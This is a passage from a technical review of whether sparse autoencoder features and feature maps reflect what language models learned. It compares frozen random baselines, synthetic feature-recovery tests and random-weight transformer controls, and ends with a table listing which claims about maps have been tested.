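The random vectors are either "even", meaning they are equally likely to point in any direction, or "matched", meaning they tend to point along the same axes as the model's activations.

The dictionaries had 73,728 features for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Each design was trained on 500 million tokens. The results below come from BatchTopK dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token.

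| Design | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, even | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, even | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder, even | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it does so. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

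Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability by having GPT-4o mini describe each of 200 features, then use the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. Their abstract reports that the baselines match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline probing score is from the frozen decoder with matched directions, but the baseline editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder. They don't name the baseline behind the 0.87, but give 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

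No single baseline matched full training on both probing and editing. In the revised version's significance tests, full training was better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs per design, the tests may have missed some real differences. The results support the narrower claim that using random parts instead of trained ones lowers performance surprisingly little on these measures.

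The editing scores from the other two layers add little evidence, because an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact and so scores about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. In layer 19 of Gemma, every design scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as an edit that changes nothing.

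### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline but also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of it being able to reach an arbitrary concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that its directions can match meaningful features only by luck.

That calculation requires a cosine of at least 0.8 between the concept and some starting direction, but a feature can respond to a concept at a much lower cosine. A feature that starts at a right angle to a concept can move 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6, which is almost 29 standard deviations above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

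A stricter limit allows less of this. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine with the starting value to 0.95, the highest cosine such a feature could reach fell to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the performance therefore remains when features can move only a little, although a cosine of 0.31 is still far above chance.

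The freedom to move matters for maps because it allows clusters to form. Suppose that several features start at right angles to one another and all shift as far as they can towards the same new direction. If $\tau$ is the required cosine with the starting value, any two of them end up with a cosine of

$$1-\tau^2,$$

which is 0.36 for $\tau$ = 0.8 and about 0.10 for $\tau$ = 0.95. A soft-frozen dictionary could therefore have real neighbourhoods, so it isn't a suitable null model for a map. An evenly random frozen decoder is a better one.

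### Readable features without neighbourhoods

If a decoder's 73,728 feature directions are drawn uniformly at random and frozen before training, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Which features are neighbours depends only on the random draw. UMAP would still assign each feature 15 neighbours and might still produce clumps, but those clumps would not reflect how the language model organises concepts.

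Features from a frozen random decoder can still be useful. The best single feature in the evenly random version scored 0.67 on probing, compared with 0.72 after full training. The published interpretability scores for frozen decoders come from the matched version. Since the two versions have similar probing scores, the evenly random one probably has many interpretable features too.

Readable labels do not validate a map's layout. This is an inference from the results of Korznikov and colleagues, who did not draw any maps. The dots on a map could each have a sensible description even if their positions were random. Better evidence would be that nearby features have more similar descriptions than distant ones. Across ordinary dictionaries, the rank correlation between the similarity of features and the similarity of their descriptions was 0.42. It should be close to zero in an evenly random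 frozen decoder, which would be easy to check.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionaries this large contain some features that match a given concept by chance. For the frozen decoder, the trained encoder probably explains more of the matches than chance does, because even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the concept's direction.

Training cannot adjust the frozen encoder's vectors to pick out particular text in this way, yet about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. An idealised case shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations fall into 1,000 tight groups, each for one kind of text. A random encoder vector gives each group a score drawn from a bell curve. The highest score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the second highest about 2.9. With a threshold between those two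 scores, the feature fires on only one kind of text. It is interpretable because the activations are grouped, even though its encoder vector is random.

A frozen decoder would also make a stricter test of lobes possible, because its random directions have firing patterns of their own.

### Directions left over from the start of training

Even an unrestricted decoder can stay close to its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues tracked a JumpReLU dictionary that eventually explained 86% of the variance. It already explained 80% after the first 5% of training, when most decoder directions had hardly moved.

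*Feature Lottery?* (2026) has a more extreme example, a dictionary of 2,048 features for Pythia-160M. The average cosine between the random starting directions and the final ones was 0.895 after one-to-one matching. The paper attributes this partly to the ease of pairing two large sets of random directions, but two such sets in 768 dimensions would have an average matched cosine of at most about 0.12, so the decoder must have stayed near its start. By the formula above, if related features shared all of their small shift from the start, their cosine would be only about 0.2. A map of this dictionary would therefore probably show much weaker clusters than a map of a dictionary whose directions had moved further.

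Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a decoder has moved far from its random initialization. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries from different seeds with a baseline of random dictionaries. When training used limited computing power and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. A map from such a run would mostly show its random starting directions. Measuring how far the decoder has moved before drawing a map would help detect this problem.

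### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features and combined an average of 20 of them in each sample. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. A true feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

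When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A map of either dictionary would have had thousands of dots, almost none of them matching a true feature. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, three of the four architectures recovered 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The BatchTopK dictionary recovered 297 and explained 71% of the variance. TopK, the fourth architecture, recovered more, but on Gemma its frozen versions were competitive with full training.

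This is a hard test. If 20 features are active, each with strength 1, the other 19 add a random error of about 0.44 to the measurement of any one feature. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the error would be about 0.26. In the easier simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered most of the features almost perfectly. The true rate for language models could therefore be well above 9%.

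Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated in more structured ways. TopK again did best, with an average cosine of 0.64 to 0.83 between each true feature and its closest match. The other architectures averaged 0.31 to 0.50 and explained 77% to 89% of the variance. These tests are good evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct directions. Neither test measures whether a dictionary places groups of related features correctly, which it could do even when individual directions are wrong.

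### Language models with random weights

The other kind of control trains the autoencoder in the same way but removes what the language model has learned. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the values but changed their positions.

An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model found many features that fire on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of others, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or the typesetting language LaTeX.

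The shuffled model's features nevertheless had a higher median score for automated interpretability than the trained model's. Single-token features are easy to describe and predict, and the shuffled model had more of them. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as well as single neurons.

A human rater preferred the trained model's features to the shuffled model's, partly because the scoring rules give points when a feature makes sensible next tokens more likely. A shuffled model makes no sensible predictions, so its features cannot get those points.

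Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What remains from training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The vectors for tokens, and the average and spread of the other weights |
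| Random weights and embeddings | Only the average and spread of the weights |
| Initial weights | Nothing |
| Noise input | The trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and then judged whether marked tokens in new passages fitted each description. The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially in the larger models, while the noise version stayed near chance. The trained and random versions also had reconstruction scores closer to each other's than to the noise version's.

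The comparison with noise shows that the random models still receive the same vector for a word each time it appears, which is enough to produce features with accurate labels. A map full of dots with readable labels could therefore come from a model that has learned nothing.

### What text and embeddings can supply

Random layers can preserve structure that was already in their input. Heap and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose that an input $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$ combines a few directions, the columns of $D$, with strengths $\mathbf{z}$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

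$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

After the random layer, the same few features are active with the same strengths, but their directions have changed. An autoencoder could therefore find them after the layer as well as before it.

Neighbourhoods can also survive in a model with random layers. A large random matrix approximately preserves angles, so if it has 2,304 outputs, a cosine of 0.6 between two directions would typically change by no more than about 0.01. The residual stream also carries each token's embedding forward alongside the output of the layers. If the trained embeddings put "Monday" near "Tuesday", features for those words could stay close even when all the layers are random. A map of single-token features would then show the learned arrangement of the embeddings but give no information about the layers.

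If the embeddings are random as well, those of different words are nearly at right angles, so most single-token features should have no close neighbors. Topics could still appear, because attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, mixes earlier tokens into each activation even when its weights are random. All the tokens in a code passage would then share a component from brackets, indentation and variable names. This mixing may be why the shuffled one-layer model had features for parts of code and LaTeX, and it could produce a diffuse code region from the text alone.

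Random layers may also make activations easier to describe with few features. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through a small random network, and autoencoders could reconstruct the network's outputs more sparsely than its inputs. This happened even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

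### Measures that separate trained from random models

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Their preprint was originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the revised title emphasises the metrics. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises reactions from interpretability researchers. It accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automated scoring method. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier observation that their automated score rewarded simple features.

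Several measures do find a difference:

- **Variety of tokens.** Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens on which each feature fires. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it stayed lower. High entropy is not enough on its own, because the noise version had it too.
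- **Effects on the output.** Bricken and colleagues had Claude judge whether tokens fitted a feature's description as likely next words. Its accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and about 50%, the chance level, for the shuffled model's.
- **Recurrence across seeds.** Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could also have high interpretability scores, but did not recur when they retrained the autoencoder.

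The lack of recurrence is a little surprising, because a feature for a common token should be easy to find again. One possible reason is that the standard dictionary in that study had only 16,384 features for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have covered different tokens or combined them differently.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing test. Part of the audit scored dictionaries at many points during training, because a useful measure should distinguish an early version from a finished one. Two measures failed more than one kind of check, though Korznikov and colleagues used neither for their main comparison. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing dictionaries than researchers had assumed. A tie between a frozen and a trained dictionary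 may therefore partly reflect an insensitive test. This insensitivity also weakens any claim that high scores confirm the trained features.

### Which controls exist for each claim

Researchers have scored random-weight models on labels, reconstruction and recurrence, but rarely on feature positions. The main exception is the evenness test by Borobia and colleagues on a random-weight copy of SmolLM2. The table lists the control that each kind of claim about a map needs. "None found" means no published test seems to exist.

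| Claim | Control that would test it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby features have related meanings | Compare descriptions and cosines in an evenly random frozen decoder | None found; real cosines are well above chance |
| Islands on the plane are groups in the full space | Map random directions with the same settings, and compare cosines within and between groups | Not reported for the Anthropic, Goodfire or Google maps |
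| Clusters share a theme | Blind ratings of clusters, random groups and neighbour lists | None found |
| The model stores narrow features close together | Train a nested dictionary on the same layer | Done; neighbours were further apart |
| Related word pairs form parallelograms | Hold out pairs or shuffle the relation labels | Done for word categories, not for Gemma's word pairs |
| Days and months lie on circles | Repeat the search in a model with random weights | None found; interventions show that Mistral uses its weekday circle |
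| Features that fire together lie together | Recompute lobes from the firing of a frozen random dictionary | Only a weaker test, with the trained dictionary's lobes |
| The whole set has a non-random shape | Compare with random directions matched to the activations, and with a random-weight model | Even random points: done. Random weights: one small model. Matched directions: none found |
| The layout survives retraining | Cluster each run separately and compare the clusters | Done for individual features; clusters only in an image model |
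| Topic regions reflect what the layers learned | Map the same model with random layers, with and without its trained embeddings | Done for labels, not for positions |
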